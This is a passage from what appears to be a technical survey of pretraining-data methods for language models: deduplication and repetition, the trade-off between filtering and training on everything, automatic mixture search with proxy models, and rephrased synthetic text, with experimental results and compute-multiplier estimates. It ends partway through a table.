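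The likely reason is that memorizing text takes up capacity. A large set that the model sees a few times is almost like fresh text, and a tiny set takes little capacity to memorize. An intermediate set appears often enough for the model to memorize it and is large enough to use much of the model's capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

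Larger models suffered more. The worst loss of compute rose from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million, and the most harmful number of repetitions fell almost in inverse proportion to model size:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

This formula gives about 8 repetitions for a 7-billion-parameter model, which would be harmless according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. But the figure of 8 is an extrapolation to a model 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula behind it must fail for large enough models, because it gives them less than one repetition. The compute losses are also uncertain, because they depend on a scaling law with three constants fitted to six runs.

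The problem matters for strict filters because they tend to keep many copies of popular pages. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates make up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much. A small random sample of the larger corpus rarely contains two copies of the same page, so an experiment on that sample leaves out most of this repetition.

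To reproduce the duplication in a longer training run, Fang and colleagues cut the corpus to 138 billion tokens while keeping groups of duplicates together. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this sample scored 34.1 on CORE and at chance on MMLU. A model of the same size trained on a random sample of 138 billion tokens scored 44.4 on CORE and 42.2 on MMLU. The filter had selected equally good text in both cases. Part of the saving measured in short runs could therefore disappear in long ones unless developers control the number of copies.

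Penedo and colleagues found with FineWeb that removing every duplicate isn't the best solution. Fang and colleagues instead set the number of copies of each document according to its quality score. From 280 billion tokens with the original duplicates, they produced a 138-billion-token training set with up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others. This raised the CORE score from 34.1 to 41.2. Keeping as many different documents as possible gave 40.4. When the pool was large enough to have plenty of good text, using one copy of each of the best documents worked at least as well as repeating them.

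### Training on everything

If repeated text eventually loses its value, a developer with enough compute should keep all available text, including the worst of it. Mohri and colleagues tested this idea by varying model size and training length to find the lowest loss that training on a given pool of text could achieve with unlimited compute.

The researchers couldn't make several passes over all of Common Crawl, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one separately. The filtered corpora shrank along with the pool, so the trade-off between quality and quantity stayed realistic. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned weight decay for each run. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text, and averaged the three losses.

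On the smallest pool, they compared five filters with no filter at all:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Not too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered pool than on the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

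DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage in this test because it had only 14 million tokens, 2.1% of 670 million. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered pool still performed better in the end.

To see how the crossing point moves, they compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on larger pools. They defined it as the number of tokens after which the model trained on unfiltered text beats the best loss that the same model can reach on the filtered text, however long it trains. These are approximate results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

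| Size of pool | Passes over the pool at crossing | Tokens processed | Passes over RefinedWeb text in a run this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion | 8 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 23 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 77 |

With a pool 15 times larger, the model needed about 150 times as many tokens before unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb. An 80-million-parameter model reached that point on the smallest pool but never would on the largest. With a larger pool, the model must therefore be larger too before the text that filtering removes becomes useful.

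These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, whose 12.6-billion-parameter model had 25 billion distinct filtered tokens, about two per parameter. The closest case in the table is the last row, where the filtered part of the pool has 1.3 tokens per parameter. In that case, filtered text stays ahead until the model has made about ten passes over the unfiltered pool. Fang and colleagues stopped after one pass over their larger corpus. In the first row, the filtered text has less than a tenth of a token per parameter, far less than any developer would choose for a model of that size.

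### Adding random and shuffled text

Mohri and colleagues then made the pool worse on purpose. In one test, they added documents made from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of letters. In another, they added more Common Crawl pages with the words on each page shuffled.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of junk. The gap narrowed in larger models, and for shuffled text it reversed. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, whose loss was still falling at 100 billion tokens. Shuffling a page keeps the same words on it, so a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related if they appear on the same page.

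Adding 20% random strings slightly improved the results, even though the strings contain no such information for a large model to learn. They may have made the repeated pages harder to memorize.

Training with shuffled pages still did one kind of damage. The model lost its advantage when the researchers measured only how well it predicted the first word of a document. At that point, nothing in the text shows whether the page is shuffled. A few words later the text does show this, and the model can use what it learned from normal pages. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a label at the start of useful documents removed most of the harm from junk.

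### Two forecasts of when to stop filtering

Mohri and colleagues used the crossing points to estimate how much compute the full 240-trillion-token pool would need to beat RefinedWeb. They got about 10³⁰ FLOPs both when they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and when they assumed four passes over the pool. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs they cite as the best estimate for the largest pre-training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

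By the formula 6ND, such a run would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters if it made four passes over the pool. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and the run would make roughly 40 passes. A run of the same length on RefinedWeb would repeat that text about 30 times in the first case and over 300 times in the second.

The fits are very close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, but they are extrapolated from far smaller runs. For the 1-billion-parameter model and the 10-billion-token pool, the crossing point is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the forecast is more than a billion times larger. The full crawl also contains a larger share of duplicates than a small sample does. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is limited.

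The filtering-rate law from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* seems to give a much lower figure than Mohri and colleagues' forecast. Keeping the whole Nemotron-CC pool would become the best choice near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 1/25,000 of the compute they forecast, if the law held that far.

Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different starting pools. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens that its developers had already cleaned, deduplicated and partly rephrased, so keeping 100% of it only skips a final round of selection. Keeping 100% of Common Crawl adds spam, broken pages and text in every other language, when the tests are in English. The same law fitted to the RefinedWeb pool reaches 100% near 10³⁰ FLOPs, which matches the other forecast only by coincidence. It would mean keeping everything that passes the RefinedWeb rules, while Mohri and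 colleagues predict that a developer should by then also keep the 87% that fails them.

The two forecasts also treat repetition differently. The filtering-rate law comes from runs that used each document once, so the best filter loosened only because larger models could learn more from weaker text. At the roughly 11 tokens per parameter used in those runs, a compute-optimal run could follow the law on Nemotron-CC up to about 10²⁵ FLOPs without repeating text. A larger run would have to repeat some, which would favor an even looser filter. Mohri and colleagues' experiments included repetition, and the filtered corpus lost partly because models eventually had nothing new to learn from it.

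Differences in the tests probably don't explain the gap. The law uses accuracy on ten benchmarks and a filter that selects text resembling them, which should keep strict filtering useful for longer. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on broad collections of text, which should make variety useful sooner. Their forecast should therefore have been the lower of the two.

At 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly the scale of large current runs, the two fitted versions of the law predict that the best choice is to keep all of Nemotron-CC in one case and about 26% of the RefinedWeb pool in the other, which is about 6.3 trillion tokens each. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that developers at this scale should loosen the last and strictest filter while keeping the basic rules that remove most of the raw crawl.

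### Labeling weak text instead of removing it

A developer may be able to keep weak text without treating it like good text. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the documents and told the model how good each one was. Before training, a language model graded each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. The researchers then put either a label from "low" to "high" or a critique of one or two sentences in front of the document, and otherwise trained the model normally. When using the finished model, they put a label or critique describing the quality they wanted in front of the question.

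The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of about 106 billion tokens, with labels only on mathematics and code, which made up 15% of the data. The average score over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Most of the gain came from mathematics and programming, including a rise from 35.8 to 50.2 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The MMLU score rose by 2.3 points, while the score on the science test ARC-Challenge fell by 2.0. They also tested the ordinary model with the same labels in front of the questions, so the improvement came from training, not from a better prompt.

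In runs that continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, labels reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 2.8. This figure includes the compute used for grading, which is fairly small. The grader activates about 3 billion parameters per token, and reading a token takes a third as many operations per parameter as training on it. Grading therefore adds about 13% to the compute of training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on the same text, or 2% if the grader reads only 15% of the text.

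Labels worked less well on ordinary web pages, which Cui and colleagues attribute to noisier grades for Common Crawl pages. They continued training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on the same mixture, once with labels on everything and once with labels only on mathematics and code. The averages were 53.2 and 53.1, compared with 46.8 without labels. But the mixture contained training questions from GSM8K, and most of the fully labeled run's gain came from that test. Excluding GSM8K, the averages are 51.1 with labels on everything, 54.7 with labels only on mathematics and code, and 49.3 without labels.

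The mixture that Cui and colleagues tested with and without labels was also already well curated. They didn't test labeled weak text against a strictly filtered corpus, or against the same good text repeated several times. Their results show that a model can make better use of a corpus when labels identify the good documents, but not whether labels would make the pages that RefinedWeb rejects worth training on at today's compute budgets.

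## Choosing how much of each source to include

A developer can improve a corpus without removing any documents by changing the proportions of its sources. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of the same 17 parts of The Pile. Accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 33.5% on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, and from 33.0% to 43.4% on HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues. On Social IQA, a test about social situations, all the models scored within 1.5 points of each other, at about the level of guessing. The mixtures were random and some were very bad, so these ranges overstate what a developer could gain over a sensible default.

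Quality filters also change the mixture, because good documents are more common in some topics than in others. To measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from this, *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, then sampled them in the same proportions as the text that passes the FineWeb-Edu filter. This kept up to 84% of the filter's gain. The method worked considerably worse for DCLM's classifier, so more of that classifier's benefit presumably comes from picking better documents within each topic. The savings from filtering and from mixing therefore overlap, and multiplying them would count some of them twice.

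### Predicting a good mixture from small runs

DoReMi, an influential automatic method from 2023, uses a small proxy model to set the weight of each source. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a minimax method, which tries to make the worst case as good as possible. As the proxy model trains, DoReMi raises the weight of the sources on which the proxy is furthest behind a reference model. The large model then trains on data mixed according to the resulting weights.

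RegMix replaced this single long run with many short ones and a regression. Many later methods follow the same steps:

1. Divide the corpus into groups by source, topic or quality.
2. Train many proxy models, each on a different random mixture of the groups, and score them.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the mixture weights.
4. Use the regression to find the mixture with the best predicted score.
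5. Train the large model on that mixture.

Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models on different mixtures, each with 1 million parameters and 1 billion tokens. They fitted a regression made of decision trees to the results, which can score a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds. They then averaged the 100 best mixtures and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on that average for 25 billion tokens. It did better than all 64 models trained on other mixtures, and matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute. General web pages had a stronger link to benchmark scores than Wikipedia did, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia is a poor source of good examples for a quality classifier.

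The Pile comes already divided into sources, but most web text doesn't. CLIMB, a method that Nvidia published in 2025, groups documents with similar content by clustering their embeddings. It then searches for a mixture in rounds, using the results of earlier proxy runs to choose more promising mixtures for the next. According to *Nemotron-CLIMB*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of the final mixture beat Llama 3.2 1B by 2.0%. The two models differ in much more than their mixtures, so this is weak evidence about the effect of mixing. Optimizing the mixture for a single field, such as social sciences, gave a 5% improvement over random sampling.

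Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared the options at each step while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The regression that produced the best mixtures is a simple one. For each task i, it predicts bits per byte on the correct answers from the list of mixture weights p:

$$f_i(p) = c_i + e^{\,a_i\cdot p}$$

The list a_i has one coefficient for each group, and a low coefficient means that the group helps with the task. For a single task, this formula gives its lowest value when all the weight goes to the group with the lowest coefficient. The program produces a varied mixture only because it minimizes the average over 52 tasks, which benefit from different groups.

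The method also restrains the result in two ways. It limits the weight of each group to

$$p_j \le \frac{kN_j}{R}$$

where N_j is the number of tokens in the group, R is the length of the final run in tokens, and k is the largest number of passes the developer will accept. With k = 4, a source of 100 billion tokens can make up at most 4% of a 10-trillion-token run. The second restraint is a penalty for moving far from the groups' natural proportions, in which each group's weight matches its share of the pool. Without the penalty, the chosen mixture had a better predicted score for the proxy models but gave worse results in models with 1 billion parameters. The search had evidently picked up some noise from the small runs.

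Chen and colleagues tested the whole method on 64 groups, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. Training on the best mixture took about a third as many steps to match the final score from training on natural proportions, a compute multiplier of 3.05 at fixed model size. This is slightly higher than the multiplier of 2.6 for DCLM's classifier over the unfiltered RefinedWeb pool.

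Natural proportions are a weak baseline, however, especially when the tests include mathematics and code and most of the pool is ordinary web text. Developers were already giving mathematics and code extra weight by hand. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that none of the methods they examined consistently achieved lower average test perplexity (a measure calculated from loss) than stratified sampling, which gives every group the same weight. That comparison predates Olmix, but it suggests that the multiplier over a reasonable guess at the proportions could be much smaller than 3.

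### Marin's 200 groups

Marin is an open project that publishes its data, code and training curves while its models train. Its largest model so far uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters to process each token. The data pipeline Held describes deduplicates 152 datasets, which removes 2.33 billion of their 18.71 billion documents. It then removes documents that share an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark, which removes 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the original 25.25 trillion. About 23.1 trillion tokens remain after both steps.

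Marin used an embedding model to assign each document to one of 40 topics and a quality scorer to put it in one of five bands, which gave 200 groups. The thresholds between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so that programs aren't held to standards meant for essays. Marin then trained just over 1,000 proxy models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each group's share of the mixture. For their own regression, Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m groups, which would be 603 runs here.

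If the groups are quality bands, the regression can give a weak band a small share of the training tokens and a strong band several passes, whereas a strict filter removes everything below its threshold. The regression can also treat topics differently, for example by keeping mediocre text on a subject that has little good text. Held argues that relatively poor documents are still useful because much of what a model will be given in use is messy.

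The final run covered 18 trillion tokens, including agentic, coding and scientific data (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Marin trained only one model at this size, so the run can't show how much compute the chosen mixture saved. Its training loss can't show this either, because loss also depends on how predictable the data is. An earlier Marin model had a lower loss partly because its mixture contained more code, which is easier to predict (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

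### Saving the best text for last

The mixture can change during training. Many developers save their best text for a final phase, often called mid-training, or annealing if the learning rate falls towards zero during it. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), Marin planned to use about 80% of 18.75 trillion tokens for pre-training and 20% for mid-training. Dial's plot of the run shows two changes of mixture.

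Placing a source late in training may help the network retain more of what it learns from that source, because the learning rate is lower by then. Early in training, the program makes large adjustments to the parameters, and later text can overwrite much of what the network learned. Near the end, the adjustments are small and little text is left. Late placement also lets a scarce source make up a large share of the text in that phase without extra repetition. A source of 500 billion tokens is under 3% of Marin's planned run but 13% of its last fifth. A long run can also use data that didn't exist when it began. For its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, Marin added newly created and newly released datasets for a phase that ran from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens.

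The benefit of putting the best text at the end of training is hard to measure, because scores usually rise when the learning rate falls, whatever the text. A fair test has to compare different data schedules in otherwise identical runs. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens from The Pile. Its method records the losses of the proxy models throughout training, not only at the end, and uses them to predict the best mixture for each stage. Models trained on the changing mixture did better across 13 tasks than models trained on the fixed mixtures from RegMix and DoReMi. They still beat RegMix when the search used 128 proxy models instead of 512. The result supports changing the mixture during training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of putting the best text at the end.

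### The cost of the proxy runs

A developer who searches for a mixture also has to pay for the proxy runs. If the mixture has a multiplier of M, the search takes S FLOPs and the final run takes F, the net multiplier is

$$\frac{M}{1+S/F}$$

Liu and colleagues estimate that their 512 proxy runs used nearly 2% as much compute as one 1-billion-parameter run. They count 1 million parameters in each proxy model, leaving out embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues inspected the published code and found that the models had closer to 15 million parameters. If compute rises in proportion, the search used about 30% as much compute as the final run.

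Olmix's own proxy models have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs each. By its rule, 64 groups need 195 runs, which take about 10²⁰ FLOPs together. The table shows how much this search would reduce a large multiplier and a small one, assuming that both hold at every scale:

| Final run | Search cost, relative to final run | Net multiplier if M = 3.05 | Net multiplier if M = 1.2 |
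|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 70% | 1.8x | 0.7x |
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 18% | 2.6x | 1.02x |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 2% | 3.0x | 1.18x |
| Marin, 23 billion active parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 0.004% | 3.05x | 1.20x |

For the smallest run, a search that finds a 1.2x improvement uses more compute than it saves, but for the largest run, the search's compute is negligible. Even if each of Marin's thousand or so proxy runs had used 40 times as much compute as one of Olmix's, together they would have used less than 1% of the final run's compute. A developer with a large compute budget can therefore use much bigger proxy models, and has good reason to.

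Developers usually have to repeat the search because they keep adding and revising datasets. Over five such updates, Chen and colleagues kept the relative weights of the unaffected groups and recalculated only the rest. This took 74% fewer proxy runs than starting again each time and retained 95% of the gain. *FastMix* (2026), which adjusts the weights by gradient descent, reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one.

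### When small runs give the wrong weights

All of this depends on whether the best mixture for small models is also best for the large one. The evidence is good for simple targets. RegMix's regression, fitted only to its tiny models, predicted how the 64 larger models would rank by loss on a single source, a collection of web pages, with a correlation of 0.97. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) also found that rankings on one source roughly hold across scales, but that ranking mixtures by an average over varied material requires larger proxy models and longer runs. In Olmix, where the target was the average over 52 tasks, the correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters and 0.90 for those with 30 million.

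*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxy runs become inaccurate when the search includes harder skills such as mathematics and code, because the models don't train for long enough. The safest approach is to use a proxy close in size to the final model. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to find a mid-training mixture that beat a hand-tuned one in a 16-billion-parameter model. That model was only twice the size of its proxy, whereas Marin's final run has nearly 800 times as many active parameters and 6,000 times as many tokens as Olmix's proxies.

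Repetition causes a more specific error, because a weight that repeats a small source very little in a short proxy run can mean dozens of passes over it in a long run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this by mixing FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, and scoring models by loss on held-out WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture had 15% WikiText, which is about five passes. In a run a sixteenth as long, the best mixture was WikiText alone, because that took only two passes. Using that weight in the full run would mean 32 passes over WikiText.

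Zhou and colleagues solve this by shrinking the source in proportion to the run. If the short run is a sixteenth as long as the full run, it uses a sixteenth of WikiText, so the same weight gives the same number of passes over the source in both. This reduced the error in the predicted weight from 85 percentage points to 10. With biomedical abstracts in place of WikiText, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

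The researchers' figure of about 6% of the target's tokens covers only one short run, and finding the best weight takes several. Trying ten mixtures would use 63% of the target's compute, because the proxy in these experiments is the same size as the final model. The researchers could also get close by fitting a trend to runs of two or more lengths without shrinking the source, which would take at least 19% of the target's tokens per mixture.

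Shrinking the source doesn't correct for the size of the proxy model. At the full 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture for a 30-million-parameter model was roughly 75% WikiText, repeated about 24 times, compared with 15% and about five times for the two largest models. A proxy of the size Olmix uses could therefore give a scarce source five times too much weight, even with the number of passes matched. Testing only on WikiText exaggerates the problem, since a search with varied tests would not give one source so much weight.

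The same risk applies to Marin's run. It drew 18 trillion tokens from a pool of about 23.1 trillion, so any group sampled at more than about 1.3 times its share of the pool has to repeat some of its text. A proxy run of a few billion tokens would repeat almost nothing unless the developers shrank the groups in proportion. Olmix's cap on the number of passes is a cruder safeguard, but it doesn't depend on the proxy models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a cap of four passes would have limited WikiText to 12.5% of the full run, close to the best value of 15%.

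## Experiments with rephrased and synthetic text

When a good source runs out, a developer can have a language model write more text. A rephraser takes most of the facts from an existing document. A model can also write from a prompt that contains only a topic or an outline, and then the facts have to come from its own parameters. Both methods produce synthetic text. Here is an invented forum post, rephrased in two common styles:

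| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | Home > Forum > Veg. black patches on bottom of my tomatos AGAIN!! not a disease apparently, they cant get enough calcium if u water on & off. watering evenly now, no more patches. 3 replies. Share |
| Encyclopedia prose | Blossom-end rot is a disorder of tomatoes in which dark patches form at the base of the fruit. It occurs when too little calcium reaches the fruit, often because of irregular watering. Even watering helps prevent it. |
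| Questions and answers | What causes black patches on the bottom of tomatoes? Too little calcium, often because of irregular watering. Is it a disease? No. How can a gardener prevent it? By watering evenly. |

Rewriting could help a network for several reasons. The new versions leave out the menu and the typos, so the network wastes less training on noise. The questions and answers look like a benchmark, so they give the network practice in the test format. All three versions state the same fact in different words, which makes the wording harder to memorize and may make the fact easier to learn. The rephraser also added the name "blossom-end rot", which isn't in the post, so some of its own knowledge passes to the new network.

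A compute saving is more useful if it comes from cleaner text, which should improve most abilities, than if it comes from practice in the test format, which may improve little besides test scores.

### From textbooks to rewritten web pages

Microsoft's phi models made synthetic text prominent in 2023. Their developers used large OpenAI models to write textbook-style text, then trained models with under 2 billion parameters on it. Some of these matched or beat models up to ten times larger. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rephrasing the Web* that nobody could tell whether the writing or the choice of topics was responsible for these results, because developers can choose topics that the tests cover. Generating billions of tokens with a model as large as GPT-3.5 was also very expensive.

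Their own method, WRAP, takes its topics from the web. They had Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, rephrase pages from C4 in passages of at most 300 tokens, because the model tended to lose information when rephrasing longer ones. The four styles were text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They mixed rephrased and original text in equal parts so that the new model would still learn to handle messy pages.

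Maini and colleagues report that adding rephrased web pages to the training data sped up training about threefold. A 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9 across all 13 tests when trained on original pages plus question-and-answer versions, and 45.8 when trained on all of C4. More than half of the gain came from two tests, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The researchers suggest that the rephrasing model corrected misconceptions as it wrote. If so, it passed some of its own knowledge to the model being trained.

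The threefold figure is uncertain because these scores barely improve with more compute. TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged only 0.9 points more than the C4 model. The speed-up looked even larger when measured by loss, since the WRAP model predicted The Pile better after 10 billion tokens than the C4 model did after 150 billion. However, the researchers considered the question-answering tests a more meaningful comparison.

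Maini and colleagues also trained models on C4 pages in which a program had replaced words with synonyms or deleted words at random. These models predicted The Pile much worse than models trained with rephrased text, so varied wording alone doesn't explain the gain from rephrasing.

### Rephrasing instead of repeating

*Nemotron-CC* matched the style of rephrasing to the quality of the page. A low-quality page got one rewrite, in Wikipedia style, to clean it up, while a high-quality page got five: Wikipedia prose, varied questions and answers, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts. The rephraser, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, produced 336 billion tokens from 403 billion low-quality ones and 1.5 trillion from 451 billion high-quality ones. The high-quality output gives a long training run much more good text to use before repeating any.

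The developers tested both halves of this rule with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing low-quality pages with their rewrites raised the average score by 1.5 points, mostly because of gains on school science and commonsense questions. MMLU fell by 1.1 points, possibly because the rephraser introduced errors, which the developers didn't check for. For the high-quality pages, they started from a mixture with eight passes over the same text and replaced four of the passes with rephrased versions. This added 0.9 points. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, eight passes over a text are as useful as fresh text 6.6 times its length, so repetition had done this mixture fairly little harm.

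*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a more direct comparison. The developers trained on the same knowledge in three ways and measured the results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8%, ten passes over a single rephrased version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different versions gave 28.9%. Rephrasing the text added 3.6 points, and varying the wording added only another 1.5. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), the developers rephrased each text at most twice in the final training run.

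### How much rephrased text to use

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of mixtures of natural and synthetic text. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was English Common Crawl without any quality filter. Mistral-7B rephrased some of it as encyclopedia prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbooks by drafting a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then writing each chapter from the outline alone. The researchers measured loss on 14 parts of The Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

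Rephrased text by itself was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse. But at large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

The multiplier of 5 to 10 needs some qualification:

- The baseline is unfiltered. Rephrasing in encyclopedia style is partly a way of cleaning text, so its saving overlaps with the saving from filtering.
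- The data experiments used a fixed model size of 1 billion parameters, which can inflate a multiplier.
- To show a tenfold saving directly, a mixture would have to match the longest web-only run after just 20 billion tokens. At larger budgets the saving depends on fitted curves, which the researchers extended to 8 trillion tokens.

The curves seem reliable when extrapolated a short way. Fits to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41%. By the Chinchilla constants, an error of that size is equivalent to about 13% more or fewer tokens.

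The saving may shrink as models grow. Among models trained on 50 billion tokens, the larger ones did worse with rephrased text alone than with web text, and slightly worse with two-thirds rephrased text than with one-third. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that larger networks benefit more from messy text.

Kang and colleagues then used about 400 more models to search for the best share of rephrased text. It was consistently about 30% for encyclopedia prose, but for questions and answers it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest. They list no shares between 20% and 50% for this search, so the 30% figure must be partly an interpolation.

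Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and scored them on 12 benchmarks. The natural text was FineWeb pages with the top grades for educational value, and the synthetic text was rephrased versions of such pages. Scores rose from 15.1 with 10% rephrased text to about 16.8 with 60 to 80%.

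The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues' test texts include novels, legal opinions and film subtitles, and a model trained mostly on tidy rewrites gets little training on similar text. Benchmarks consist of questions, which the rewrites often contain. Kang and colleagues also found little difference in loss between one-third and two-thirds rephrased text in their 1-billion-parameter models, so a developer can choose a share within that range with little effect on loss.

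At the low end of Niklaus and colleagues' range, the first 10% of rephrased text provided about two-thirds of the largest gain over the score without rephrased text, which was 11.8. That 10% was only 2 billion tokens, which seems too few to teach a network much new knowledge but plenty to teach it the format of questions and answers.

### DatologyAI's speed-ups

The company DatologyAI reports the largest speed-ups on benchmarks, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025). DatologyAI sells data curation, and its method, BeyondWeb, is part of the product. BeyondWeb rephrases web pages in many styles, including questions and answers and more instructive prose. In the main tests, 60% of the training tokens came from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus, and 40% from one of several synthetic datasets. These are average scores over 14 benchmarks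 for 8-billion-parameter models trained on 180 billion tokens:

| Synthetic 40% | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 56.6 |
| Questions and answers in WRAP's style | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC's rephrased high-quality pages | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 63.7 |

The model trained with BeyondWeb matched the final RedPajama score after 23.2 billion tokens, a multiplier of 7.7. It matched the final Nemotron-CC score after 66.2 billion tokens, a multiplier of 2.7.

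Part of the larger multiplier comes from filtering, because BeyondWeb's source pages were a strictly selected part of DCLM's corpus, while the baseline is close to raw web text. The multiplier of 2.7 is a better estimate of what DatologyAI's recipe adds, since Nemotron-CC's developers also rephrased pages that classifiers had selected. The two datasets still differ in their source pages as well as their prompts.

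The gains also varied by benchmark. On the harder half of the ARC science questions, the BeyondWeb model scored 16.8 points more than the RedPajama model. On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which depend more on general language skill and everyday knowledge, its lead was only 2 to 3.5 points. Filters aimed at benchmarks produced a broadly similar pattern.

Outsiders can't easily check these results because DatologyAI hasn't released the data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts from the BeyondWeb paper, "continue" and "summarize", and neither produced better training data than DCLM's corpus. But DatologyAI had used those prompts only as baselines, so this didn't test BeyondWeb itself. The multipliers also leave out the compute used for rephrasing. *RePro* (2025) reports that a different rephrasing method still won at 1 billion parameters after counting that compute.

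### Which explanations hold up

DatologyAI's smaller experiments are more useful for finding out why rephrasing works. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. The other half varied:

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5 |
| Randomly chosen web text | 45.6 |
| More good web text | 46.2 |
| Continuations of good web text by a language model | 46.2 |
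| Summaries of good web text | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Rephrased random web text | 48.6 |
| Rephrased good web text | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Replacing repeated text with fresh text of the same quality added 0.7 points, while replacing it with rephrased versions of itself added 3.7. Having more distinct text therefore explains only a small part of the benefit of rephrasing. Summaries added 1.2 points, presumably because they contain more facts per token.

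DatologyAI also tested the effect of format with natural text. Conversations, such as support chats and question forums, make up under 4% of RedPajama. Raising their share to 50% improved the score by 0.9 points, with almost no gain beyond 20%. Other formats might have a larger effect, because a support chat is much less like a benchmark than a page of short questions with correct answers.

Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of prompts gives format a larger role. Half of each training mixture was top-graded FineWeb pages, and the other half was a version of such pages rephrased by the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma 3:

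| Rephrased half | Score |
|---|---|
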